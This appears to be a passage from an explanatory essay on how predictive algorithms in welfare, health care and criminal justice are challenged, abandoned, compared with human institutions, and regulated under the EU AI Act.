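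Consultation should help people notice a trade-off before a developer has settled it for them, but it doesn't determine who prevails if they still disagree. Amsterdam went ahead with its pilot even though its council of welfare recipients had advised against it. Consultation may improve a system that everyone broadly wants, but people who object to the whole idea need some way to stop it.

### How organisations come to drop an algorithm

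In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns to get rid of algorithms in fields such as hiring, policing, health care and benefits. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems by the time of writing. The researchers describe six phases, which can overlap or repeat: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Critics first learn of the system, then gather evidence about it and publicise what they find. If a campaign reaches the last phase, the owner or a higher authority shuts the system down.

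One of the slower campaigns against an algorithm was in Arkansas. The state introduced an algorithm that set how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid received, and many of them lost hours. One of them asked the state to turn the algorithm off and go back to assessment by people. Nobody at the state could explain the cuts. The state gave up the algorithm three years later, after a court invalidated it.

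Accuracy tests would probably miss some faults that recipients notice. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an automated home care assessment that included a question about foot problems. An assessor answered no for someone whose foot had been amputated. A caseworker with any discretion would have seen that the rule defeated its purpose, but the software had nowhere to record that judgment.

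Johnson and colleagues chose cases partly for variety and for how much public information existed, so 24 out of 40 isn't a success rate. They also suspect that owners had unpublished reasons for giving up some systems, such as pressure from shareholders. The more useful finding is that most of the abandoned systems had already been in use, so people had to live with the harm while they gathered evidence of it. Critics who learn of a plan early have a chance to prevent the harm, but they must argue from predictions, which an organisation can more easily dismiss.

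### The case against predicting people's futures

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, criticise systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to an individual and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. Their examples include COMPAS, which scores people's risk of reoffending. They argue that such systems share flaws that are hard to fix technically and that cancel out the promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They would therefore shift the burden of proof to anyone who wants to use such a system, and regard it as illegitimate until that person shows how it avoids the flaws.

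Several of the flaws have come up in earlier cases, including poor proxies, populations that differ from the training data and uneven errors between groups. Another is that predicting an outcome doesn't show how to prevent it. For example, a model may correctly predict that a defendant will miss a court date, but if the reason is that the defendant has no way to get there, a bus ticket would work better than jail. The court could therefore make the worse choice even if the model's predictions were perfectly accurate.

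The version published in 2024, which draws on a review of 387 reports, articles and other documents, instead argues that these concerns cause predictive optimisation "to fail on its own terms". This claim is easier to defend because its standard is what developers promised, so readers don't have to share a theory of legitimacy.

The claim that the flaws are hard to fix seems too strong as a general rule. Changing the target of the hospital risk score removed most of the measured disparity, and the second sepsis model avoided much of what was wrong with the first. In both cases, though, patients and hospitals wanted roughly the same thing, and a prediction could only bring someone extra attention. The claim is much more persuasive for decisions about jail or fraud investigations, where a wrong prediction harms the person it describes and that person may have no practical way to dispute it.

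### Whether people would decide better

The obvious objection to not deploying an algorithm is that the people who would otherwise decide are biased too. Amsterdam faced this objection when it stopped its pilot. People also treat similar cases differently and can't always explain their reasoning.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that an algorithm should be compared with the whole institution that makes a decision, rather than with an individual decision maker. Institutions rarely leave decisions about jobs, loans or benefits to one person's judgement, because individuals are biased and their reasoning is hard to examine. They require decision makers to follow rules and give reasons, and they let people challenge the result. An algorithm can weaken these protections, which a comparison with one person would miss.

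This is a good answer to anyone who compares a model with a lone, prejudiced official, but it doesn't show that the institution makes better decisions. An agency could in principle keep its appeals process and use a model too. Which option does less harm is a factual question that could be tested as in the Swedish trial, by running both processes side by side on comparable people.

Such comparisons are harder in criminal justice because when a judge jails someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. A court couldn't ethically jail people at random to find out, but it could randomise which judges see the risk score. It could then compare how many people each group of judges jails and how many of those released are later arrested. Without this kind of evidence, claims that humans are worse or that the model is better are untested.

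### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes some of these steps compulsory and rules out a few uses. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that assess someone's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It permits many other predictive systems, including ones that help decide who gets public benefits, credit, a job or a place at a school, but classes them as high-risk. AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, is also high-risk.

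Under the Act's original timetable, the high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Organisations therefore need to check the amended timetable before relying on the original dates.

Under these rules, a developer must state the system's intended purpose, set metrics and thresholds that suit that purpose, and then test the system against them. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its instructions must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how the system performs for the particular groups it will be used on. The developer must keep monitoring the system's performance after release.

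The Act sets no minimum accuracy and leaves the choice of metric largely to developers and technical standards. A developer could still pick a convenient metric but would have to link it to a stated purpose, which gives regulators and buyers something to challenge. The details of the test also matter, because the AUROC of Epic's first sepsis model depended heavily on which predictions the evaluators counted.

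Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance must also assess how most kinds of high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must describe how they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of the affected groups where appropriate, but the Act doesn't require consultation or give those groups a veto.
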